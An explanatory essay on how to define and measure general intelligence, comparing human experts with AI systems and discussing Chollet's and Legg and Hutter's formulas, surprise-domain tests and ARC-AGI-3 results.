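A definition could instead compare a system with one person at a time. A machine would pass if it could do everything that at least one generally intelligent person can do. The physicist, the blind doctor and the patient with amnesia would all pass, because each matches herself. A machine that could do everything the blind doctor can do, including her job, would also pass, and it would be odd to deny it general intelligence because it could not see. But a machine would only have to match the least able person who counts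 as generally intelligent, and someone would have to decide who that is.

### Expertise without ordinary competence

The pass rates show that a strict floor is a bad description of people, but it may still be a good requirement for machines. A doctor's expertise builds on ordinary competence, so a hospital that hires her doesn't check whether she can read a timetable. A machine may have expertise without that competence, so its success at something difficult is much weaker evidence that it can do easier things.

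Clear examples of this existed well before language models. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a student's program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as finding the next number in a sequence, and could do nothing else. IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The post on autism suggests that earlier AI researchers would have expected that feat to require general intelligence, but Watson plainly didn't have it.

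By 2025 people were joking about the gap between AI's performance on difficult tasks and on everyday ones. The post about what people do opens with Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could "reliably plan me a weekend trip to Boston". The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

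In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had not yet shared a formal paper, but he released millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community of users certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

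Whether the trip to Boston came first depends on what counts as planning it. In early 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues tested language models on TravelPlanner, a benchmark that asks for itineraries that meet a budget and other constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of the requests. Later that year Yilun Hao and colleagues got acceptable plans for more than 90% of them. They had a language model translate each request into formal constraints, then used a conventional solver to find a plan that met those constraints, which the language model was bad at doing itself.

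By 2025 GPT-5 could do at least some planning itself, and it got full marks for planning on the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. One problem in the battery is to plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between London and each of the other cities. London must therefore come in the middle and Bucharest at the end. The stays add up to 16 days, but each of the two travel days counts for both cities, so the traveller is in Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

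This puzzle, though, states every constraint. Someone planning a real weekend for a friend has to find out what he likes, notice that he hasn't mentioned his bad knee, and decide when to stop asking questions and book something. The post about what people do gives the harder example of planning a child's summer activities, where a parent has to fit camps around the schedules of friends, relatives and other carers, and know when to check an assumption.

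The consultancy Forrester thinks AI still lacks part of this. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) announced that OpenAI's Astra model met Forrester's own, fairly undemanding definition of AGI, but added that current models don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a person's preferences over months. This is the judgment of a company that sells advice about such things, not a test result, but it suggests that AI's remaining weakness is in knowing the traveller rather than planning the trip. So the joke was wrong about trips that someone has fully specified, but may have been right about the kind of help a good friend gives.

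A mathematician who commented on the post objected to the comparison, arguing that anyone who proved a major conjecture would have to manage complexity, exercise judgment and come up with new ideas, which are the abilities that planning supposedly needs and mathematics doesn't. This is a fair description of human mathematicians, and probably in some sense of whatever produced a proof of 250,000 pages. But a machine that can manage the complexity of a proof may not be able to manage a family's summer plans, and the only way to find out is to test it on both.

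That is a strong argument for testing ordinary competence separately in machines, but a weaker one for making it part of the definition of AGI. A tester can report that a system is brilliant at mathematics and poor at arranging travel without first deciding whether to call it an AGI.

### Should most people meet the definition?

According to the LessWrong essay, a definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person, because people are the standard examples of it. The essay divides AGI into three grades. "Baby AGI" can solve novel problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack other abilities, such as long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer, but not necessarily physical tasks. The essay recommends the existing term *superintelligence*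 for a system that can do what the smartest people can do.

One commenter replied with the opposite view, that a definition of AGI "sucks" if it *includes* most humans, because most people can't do the things that make humanity interesting, such as advancing science. The commenter also argued that changing the meaning to cover ordinary ability would mislead people. They have read for years that AGI might kill everyone, so they will assume that anything called AGI is that dangerous.

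The essay's author answered that the best-known warnings, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, are about superintelligence, not AGI. This is a reasonable reply about those books, but it doesn't show that most readers distinguish the two terms. The disagreement is partly about words, because both writers could agree on exactly what a given model can do and how dangerous it is, and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI.

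As a compromise, another commenter suggested that perhaps an AGI should perform every computer task at the level of a median human "who has been given one month of training". Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play a decent casual game. This standard would require a keen beginner's skill at specialised tasks, where the median untrained person has almost none.

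The proposal also excludes every human being. There are more than 800 occupations, so training for a month in each would take about 67 years. A person who did this would have forgotten most of the early training by the end, and would still be far from qualified as a doctor. The proposal therefore describes something with very wide and shallow knowledge, unlike the experts whose general intelligence was the starting point of the argument.

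The essay accepts the proposal but changes it to allow that the system may need the same training a person would get, since no machine could know a particular organisation's confidential procedures in advance. With this change, the compromise tests what the system can learn rather than what it can already do. If the learning budget is one month per task, the doctor no longer has to train for 67 years, because the tester can pick a few tasks and see how well she does each after a month of training. She might fall below the median on some of them, so the test would still need to allow exceptions.

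### Different definitions for different purposes

An employer who wants to replace a worker needs a machine that does one job well. If the job is translating contracts, the machine needs professional skill at translation and the ordinary competence the job depends on, such as noticing that a client has sent the wrong file. It hardly matters whether it can cook or recognise a tune. Someone forecasting the effect on the whole economy needs to know how many jobs machines could do this well. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a group that evaluates AI systems, uses a definition suited to this purpose: AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even when a project lasts for months. The charter's definition is of the same kind.

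Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a separate name, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. They point out that a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone does. A definition based on income would also make a system's generality depend on the market. If the price of translation collapsed because machines were doing it, those machines would seem to become less general without losing any ability.

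Any floor is risky as a warning of danger, because a machine can do great harm without ordinary competence. A system that could design a new pathogen but couldn't organise a weekend away would fail the typical-person floor, and a government that waited for AGI before acting would act too late. METR notes that serious risks could come from systems that fall short of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly use specific abilities to define "Pandemic AI", "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Recursive AI", which could do AI research without human help. They say some of these may arrive before AGI and others after it.

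Levels can also help identify risks that a single threshold for "most tasks" would miss. Morris and colleagues expect job losses to become a major concern at the Expert level and most extreme risks to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, while at lower levels the danger comes mainly from people misusing the system. They add that the order in which a system gains abilities matters, since one that is strong in chemical engineering but weaker in ethics could be dangerous.

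To describe minds and say what the doctor and the physicist have in common, we need a definition that both of them meet. The best-human standard and the charter's definition fail this test, and so does a strict typical-person floor, which excludes anyone below the median at something. A floor with exceptions would still work, as would a requirement to match at least one generally intelligent person on every task. Neither explicitly requires the ability to learn anything lasting, so the patient with amnesia could meet both.

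## How to measure the learning of a new skill

A definition of general intelligence that requires learning needs a way to measure learning, which most intelligence tests don't do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call these tests static because they consist of one-off problems that show what a person can do at the time of the test. In a dynamic test, the tester also teaches. She sets a problem, tells the learner how he did, sets another, and watches how his answers improve. Psychologists haven't widely adopted dynamic tests, which take up a lot of the tester's time and give her more chances to favour someone. When the learner is a machine, a computer program can do the teaching, which avoids much of these problems.

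The tester still has to decide what counts as learning well, and that is harder than it sounds.

### Two people learn bookkeeping

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a doctor and a physicist both study bookkeeping until they score 80% on the same exam. The doctor needs 40 hours and the physicist needs 70. But the doctor used to run her own practice, so she already knew about invoices and payroll, and a typical beginner would need 60 hours to learn what she knew. The physicist knew only a little about spreadsheets, which would take a beginner 10 hours to learn.

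| | Doctor | Physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study | 40 | 70 |
| Prior knowledge, in hours | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The doctor needed less study time than the physicist, but the physicist learned faster once prior knowledge is taken into account. Suppose a typical beginner takes 100 hours to reach 80%. The doctor started with 60 hours' worth of knowledge and took 40 more, so she learned at the typical pace. The physicist started with 10 hours' worth and took 70 more, when a typical learner would have needed 90.

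The ranking depends on how much an hour of prior knowledge counts. If it counts as w hours of study, the doctor's total is 40 + 60w and the physicist's is 70 + 10w. The totals are equal at w = 0.6. Below that, the doctor's is lower and she ranks first. The ranking also depends on the estimate of what she already knew. If her experience of running a practice was worth 35 hours rather than 60, then at w = 1 her total falls from 100 to 75, below the physicist's 80.

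A clinic that needs its accounts done next month should hire the doctor, whichever total is right. The physicist's lower total matters more to an employer who expects to move people between unfamiliar jobs. But results from one subject are weak evidence of how well someone will learn another, since Stake's pupils' results on one task only weakly predicted their results on the next.

### Chollet's formula

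François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also adds prior knowledge to experience, but he counts both in units of information instead of hours. Roughly, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ (p × GD ÷ (P + E))]

The average covers a **scope of tasks** that the tester has to specify. A program might score highly on board games and zero on professions, so a score can't be interpreted without its scope. The **skill threshold**, θ, is the level that counts as having learned the task, such as 80% on the bookkeeping exam. Another version of the formula uses the highest level the learner can reach instead. The tester chooses the weight, ω, according to how much she values the task.

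The sum runs over every course of training that would get the learner to the threshold, and p is the probability of each course. A learner who could pass only with an exceptionally gifted teacher therefore gets little credit, and a task that no course could teach her adds nothing to her score.

The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, so they measure knowledge by the length of programs. Suppose the shortest program that could pass the bookkeeping exam is 1,000 bits long.

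- **Priors (P)** are the share of that program that the learner's starting knowledge supplies. If a programmer who could draw on everything the doctor knew would need only 400 more bits, then P = 0.6.
- **Experience (E)** is the share that the training supplies. Each lesson reduces the number of bits still missing, and E adds up these reductions. A lesson on something the learner already knows adds nothing. If she has forgotten last week's lesson and sits through it again, it counts twice.
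- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share that the exercises leave out. It starts from the shortest program that would get every exercise in the course right, together with the learner's starting knowledge, and asks how much of the 1,000 bits somebody would still have to add to pass the exam.

If a bookkeeping exam repeats the exercises from the course, its generalization difficulty (GD) is zero, and the learner gets no credit for passing. GD is higher if the exam includes topics the course didn't cover, such as foreign currencies and customers who never pay. GD is also zero if the learner could do the whole task from the start, so a pocket calculator would get no credit for arithmetic.

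Converting the hours in the example to shares of the program gives the doctor P = 0.6 and E = 0.4, and the physicist P = 0.1 and E = 0.7. If GD is 0.3 for both, the doctor's fraction is 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.3 and the physicist's is 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.375, which is 25% higher. The real gap would probably be wider, because GD depends on starting knowledge, and the doctor's would lower the GD of the exam.

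Hours are a reasonable stand-in for the amount of information a learner receives. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) notes that researchers can quantify Chollet's terms in different ways. But a slow reader and a fast one get the same information from a textbook in different amounts of time, and a machine might read a thousand textbooks in a morning. Chollet's formula would count the information in those books but not the time spent reading them. He treats efficiency with time or energy as a separate matter that a tester might also care about.

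In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that learning efficiently is one way to show intelligence. The example of the amnesic doctor, who cannot acquire lasting skills but still solves difficult cases, supports that doubt.

### How training data buys skill

The measure divides by experience because a developer can make up for poor learning with more data. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, says in *ARC-AGI Series* that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" skill.

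The crudest way to learn a new skill is to memorise answers. Suppose a bookkeeping exam draws its questions from a pool of 10,000, and a program stores the answer to every question it sees. After about 16,000 questions picked at random, with repeats, it will have seen 80% of the pool and will score about 80%, the same as the doctor and the physicist. After 46,000 it will score 99%. If the examiner then adds questions about a new tax, the program will get none of them right. The examiner could have detected this weakness from the 16,000 questions the program needed to reach 80%, but not from its exam score alone.

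Chollet's real-life example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, roughly 39,000 times as much as a person who has played for 10,000 hours. It could also handle only a small selection of the game's characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it within days.

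That last point is weaker than it sounds, since the program won more than 99% of over 7,000 public games. It was extremely good at the game, and it hadn't simply memorised positions, because no two games are alike. But its victories don't show that it would learn a different game quickly. A person who beats the champions has almost certainly learned fast, because nobody lives long enough to do it slowly, whereas a program can have 45,000 years of practice.

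### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure came twelve years before Chollet's and has no term for prior knowledge or experience. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and take "wide" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses what to do next. Its universal intelligence is:

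Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

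Oddly, this measure can rank a specialist below a very simple program. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would get nearly full marks for chess. But if the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe, full marks would add only about 10^−301 to its total score. A program that remembers which action worked last time, and usually repeats it, would score higher overall because it would learn easy patterns in many simple environments where Deep Blue could do nothing.

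The agent has to learn because nobody tells it which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose each coin lands on one side 90% of the time, but the player doesn't know which side.

| Player | Correct if coins favour heads | Correct if coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "two" | 81% | 1% | 41% |
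| Always guesses "one" | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Watches, then guesses the commonest result | Nearly 81% | Nearly 81% | Nearly 81% |

A player with a fixed habit can do well by luck in one version of the game, but only a player who learns can do well in both. No set of fixed habits could do very well across all computable environments. So universal intelligence is a measure of competence across a range of tasks so wide that only a learner could be competent at them.

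Legg and Hutter's measure also gives full credit for prior knowledge. If bookkeeping were one of the environments and gave a reward for each correct set of accounts, the doctor would start earning rewards after 40 hours and the physicist after 70, so the doctor would score higher. Chollet's formula ranks the physicist higher. Legg and Hutter reject the idea of judging intelligence relative to the resources behind it. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They do think an agent that learns quickly from data deserves a higher score, and their measure gives it one because it starts earning rewards sooner.

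The preference for simple environments is the most disputed part. Legg and Hutter base it on Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. Both rules fit the first four numbers, so anyone who says 10 is relying on a preference for simple rules. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A doctor might agree, since she cares about the environments her patients live in, even if they take many bits to describe.

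### A domain nobody has announced

A tester can't use every computable environment, so she has to pick a few domains, and the results depend heavily on how new those domains are to the learner. The LessWrong post *General intelligence test* proposes using a domain that nobody has announced. It argues that anyone who knows the questions in advance can build a program to answer them. Even the Turing test may be too predictable, since people produce millions of conversations an hour for programs to copy. The tester should therefore choose from the whole range of real-world problems, and may change the rules or cheat. The post counts a system as generally intelligent if it "doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment".

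Testing a system in one surprise domain isn't enough. A system that can learn half of the domains on the tester's list has a 50% chance of passing a test in one chosen at random, but only a 3% chance of passing in all of five. If it can learn 90% of them, it has a 59% chance of passing in all five, and the tester would need 29 domains to bring that below 5%. The domains also have to be chosen at random, because testers who choose whatever comes to mind will probably choose things people often write about, which a language model is likely to know already.

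A test in a surprise domain works only once, because developers can prepare for that domain afterwards. Next year's systems therefore need a different one. If they do better, it may be because they learn better or because the new domain is easier. Running the new test on last year's systems as well would help to distinguish these explanations.

Commenters on the post mostly objected to the word "stupidly". One pointed out that people fail even in ordinary surroundings, such as an HTML file with a typo. The author conceded that the test was unfair to AI and that he couldn't think of one that every general intelligence would pass and everything else would fail. So, as with other learning tests, passing it would be stronger evidence of general intelligence than failing it would be of its absence.

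Another commenter drew much the same distinction between competence and learning, but called them *knowledge* and *adaptability*. This commenter suggested that an AI with enough knowledge could take the jobs of knowledge workers, but would need adaptability to do the job of *creating* knowledge workers. A secret domain helps test adaptability only if the system's existing knowledge doesn't cover it.

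### A surprise job

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a more practical version in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). His Turing-AGI Test lasts several days. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs a work task without revealing it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call centre operator, then take calls and get feedback. A machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

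Ng's main complaint about existing benchmarks is that developers know what they contain and end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. He also hopes the test will reduce hype, and says it would be good if every system failed at first.

The test has a major advantage over an exam because it includes a period of training, but its result wouldn't show how much of the performance came from that training. A language model has read a great many customer complaints and polite replies, so it might take calls well on the first morning and learn almost nothing afterwards. The judge could check for this by having each candidate take some calls before the training as well. She could also invent a product with unusual faults, so that nobody could handle the calls without learning about it.

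A reader on the forum of *The Batch*, Ng's newsletter, asks whether any human-designed test can be novel enough to keep a machine from relying on known patterns. Probably none can, but people training for a new job also rely on patterns they know, such as how to calm someone down. Generalisation difficulty is a matter of degree, and a useful test needs only enough of it that known patterns alone won't suffice.

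### Teaching, time and the final score

Once the tester has chosen a domain, she has to decide how much to teach. Even limited feedback can reveal a lot. Suppose the bookkeeping exam has 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and candidates can retake it as often as they like but learn only their total score. A candidate who knows nothing about bookkeeping can answer A to everything, then change one answer at a time and see how the total changes. She needs at most two changes to find each right answer, so she can get a perfect score within 42 attempts while learning only the answers to that exam. The tester can prevent this by using new questions for each attempt.

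The form of the teaching matters as well as the amount. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. A tester who uses coloured lights may therefore underestimate them. She can't explain to a rat what she wants, so she has to reward it when it does the right thing. Rewards also work for machines that don't understand language, but then a low score may mean that the learner never worked out what the task was. The commenter who distinguished adaptability from knowledge argued that a test should take account of how good the instruction is and how well it suits the learner.

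AI systems are also harder to assess because people help them in ways that don't look like teaching, such as choosing instructions and training settings, which Kriuk counts as human input. One solution is to write the teaching materials first, give the same ones to people and machines, and let nobody adjust the system after that. Another is to let engineers help but record their hours. If a system learns bookkeeping in ten minutes after two engineers have spent a week preparing it, the week of preparation matters more than the ten minutes in judging the result.

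The length of the test also affects which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round and sticks to it. The other spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the explorer trails by 36 points to 90. It catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. A test that is much shorter or longer than the job can therefore lead a tester to pick the wrong agent.

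Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by building urgency into each environment, which has a fixed amount of reward. If most of the reward is available early, slow learners miss it. In real jobs, too, the urgency of learning often depends on the task. A doctor who takes three years to learn how to treat a new disease may be too late for an epidemic, but the same delay matters much less for arthritis.

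The score could be the time taken to reach a set level, the level reached after a set time, or what the learner still knows months later. These can rank people differently. Ackerman's work suggests that the people who improve fastest at first may not end up the best. Retention is harder to measure, because a person who can no longer do something may still relearn it quickly. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory by how much time he saved when relearning the same list. If the doctor fails a bookkeeping exam five years later but needs only 10 hours to get back to 80%, she has saved 30 of her original 40 hours, or 75%. An AI system that keeps a lesson only until the end of a conversation would save no time when relearning it in a new one.

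Chollet suggests another score, the amount of feedback a learner needs before it succeeds. This avoids a simple pass or fail and comes closer to what teachers mean by a quick student.

### Which people to compare with

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. But some humans learn more efficiently than others, so the result would depend on which humans the system is compared with. Commenters on *General intelligence test* made this point about the Turing test, where student volunteers would set a very different standard from people chosen at random from the whole world, some of whom can barely read.

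Ng's test compares the machine with a skilled human, which could mean either of two people. If it means someone who has answered phones for ten years, the machine has a few days to match a decade of experience, which it can hardly do unless it already had most of the skill. Our doctor would fail this version of the test. If it means a skilled professional from another field who gets the same few days of training, the test compares how well the two learn, and our doctor might well pass.

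The fairest comparison group for a test of learning would be people with the same prior knowledge as the system. No such people exist for a language model, which may have read more about bookkeeping than any accountant but has no practical experience of it. A tester can at least compare the system with several groups, such as complete beginners, people from related jobs and trained bookkeepers, and report where it falls among them.

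Some researchers would stop comparing AI systems with humans. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge centre for human-inspired AI, describes an article in *Science* that objects to asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human. That seems right for many practical purposes. A hospital, for example, mainly wants to know whether a system will help its patients. But the argument from experts is about what people and machines have in common, and it is hard to see how to test that without testing both.

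### Where the measure breaks down

Nobody can calculate either formula exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings of digits in order, uses the first program to check each one, and prints the first string whose complexity is over a billion bits. The second program would be far shorter than a billion bits. But it prints the string, so the string's complexity can't be over a billion bits. This contradiction means the first program can't exist.

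In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated the scores of learning programs by running them in a random sample of simple environments. The estimates still depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, because an environment that is simple in one language may be complicated in another. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admit that nobody has an elegant solution.

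José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test counts how long a program takes to run as well as its length, which makes complexity computable. Its questions ask for the next letter in sequences such as *a, d, g, j* (complexity 9, answer *m*) or *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* (complexity 12, answer *g*). It gives sensible results with people. But the test is static, so it measures how well someone spots a pattern, not how they improve. And to apply Chollet's formula to medicine, someone would have to write out the shortest program for being a good doctor, which nobody could do.

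Prior knowledge is harder to measure in practice. Chollet calls a full accounting of it "generally impractical". With people, a tester can at least ask how long a beginner would take to learn what the doctor already knew. With a language model, she could in theory train a second model on the same text minus everything about bookkeeping, then count how many more examples it needed to learn the skill. That would be very expensive, and the remaining text would still cover related subjects such as tax law, spreadsheets and bankruptcy.

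It is also unclear how far back to start counting the hours. The doctor and the physicist could both read and do sums before they opened a bookkeeping manual, and both had brains shaped by evolution. If all this counts as another 1,000 hours each, their totals rise from 100 and 80 hours to 1,100 and 1,080, and the physicist's advantage falls from 25% to less than 2%. So "25% more efficient" means little unless the tester says which prior knowledge she left out. A person and a machine start with different knowledge, so leaving it out could change which of them appears more efficient.

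ARC Prize tries to avoid having to measure prior knowledge by using tasks that depend only on what people are born with or pick up very early, such as the idea of an object. It leaves out English because a test in English would favour whoever had seen more of it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026) describes the tasks in the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, as game-like puzzles that the player has to work out while playing. Leaving out prior knowledge makes the comparison cleaner, but it also leaves out part of how experts learn. A doctor learning physics uses her English, her algebra and her memory of school experiments the whole time, so a test that excludes them measures only part of what she would be doing.

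Unlike the bookkeeping example, the claim "She could learn it, given enough time" sets no limit on the hours. Legg and Hutter note that a learner with no deadline might succeed by trying a vast number of possible solutions, which takes hardly any intelligence. The claim is also impossible to disprove, like Hassabis's claim about what brains can learn in theory. Someone might instead say that a doctor who remembers her school mathematics would pass a first-year university physics exam after 600 hours of ordinary teaching. That could easily be wrong, and a tester could check it by teaching physics to some doctors.

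## What learning tests show about AI systems

ARC-AGI, the series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, is probably the best-known attempt to measure how well machines learn something new. In each task in the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple made-up example, the rule is to fill every closed shape with red. People take about 30 seconds over a typical task from the first version and about five minutes over one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

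AI systems did poorly on these puzzles for years. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of them, and the winner in 2025 scored 24% on the harder second version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on that version in 2026 was 91.25%.

Even a very hard puzzle of this kind gives the solver all the evidence at the start. A doctor with a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and a student in a laboratory has to decide what to try. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests the ability to decide what evidence to gather, using small games instead of puzzles.

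### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. In one maze-like game, the player has to navigate, fight guards and avoid moving patrols.

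The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. To rule out luck, they required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent exploring. For each completed level:

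level score = (human baseline ÷ AI system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, which can offset inefficiency on other levels but not a failure to finish. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a game with seven levels the weights total 28, so a system that matched the baseline on the first four and then got stuck would score 10/28, or about 36%.

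Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect the baseline.

At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that "Humans score 100%." This means that some people could solve each game, but a typical person would not have solved them all. The foundation kept a game if at least two of its ten testers finished it. A game that each tester had only a 20% chance of finishing would pass this check about 62% of the time. Most games were probably easier than that, since six or more people finished many of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

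### From under 1% to 100%

At launch the best model scored 0.5%. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. If the private games are about as long, completing only the first level of each at the human pace would have earned 1/28 of the full score, or 3.6%. So the models were mostly failing the first level, which serves as a tutorial, or taking far too many actions to complete it.

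The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Results from (2026) | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The private games are harder than the public ones, so the average person would presumably do no better on them. The last four models in the table therefore probably outscore a typical person even on the standard setup, though Gemini 4 Argon only narrowly.

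On its adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI system might need much more exploration than a person even when it solved a game. The test measures experience by the number of actions, so by that measure Astra learned these games from less experience than people did.

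The measure counts only moves, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a system can think for as long as it likes before each one. It also leaves out money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra learned more efficiently than people in terms of actions, but it cost about 27 times as much per game.

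### What the test setup adds

The gap between the last two columns of the table comes from the test setup, meaning the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI began looking into this because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on two-dimensional puzzle games.

It found two causes. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

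Neither change gives the model any information about the games, so neither supplies relevant prior knowledge. Human testers remember their thinking from a minute ago, so the adapted setup is the fairer comparison for learning. The standard setup is more like testing the amnesic doctor with a notebook, where her score depends partly on how well she takes notes. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats every developer's model alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

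ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted setup, even with effort set to "none". At least for this model, keeping its earlier work affected the score far more than reasoning effort did.

Some setups add more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happened, and uses the program to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games this way, without any change to their weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Opus played first, Fable replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the higher score counted. The setup supplies prior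 knowledge of a general kind, similar to the habits of investigation that Schunn and Anderson's psychologists brought to a problem outside their speciality.

A setup can also contain knowledge of particular games. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build setups around three public games and then tested them on the rest. One setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, without learning anything.

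A tester can tell these cases apart by using games that the setup's builders have never seen. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on such games, so its score is much better evidence of learning than a perfect score on the public ones.

### Practice on similar games

A model may also have trained on puzzles like those in the test. Its developer can have it invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat this until the model has seen millions. A supposedly new puzzle will then be much like one it has already seen. In Chollet's formula, prior knowledge goes up and generalisation difficulty goes down, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

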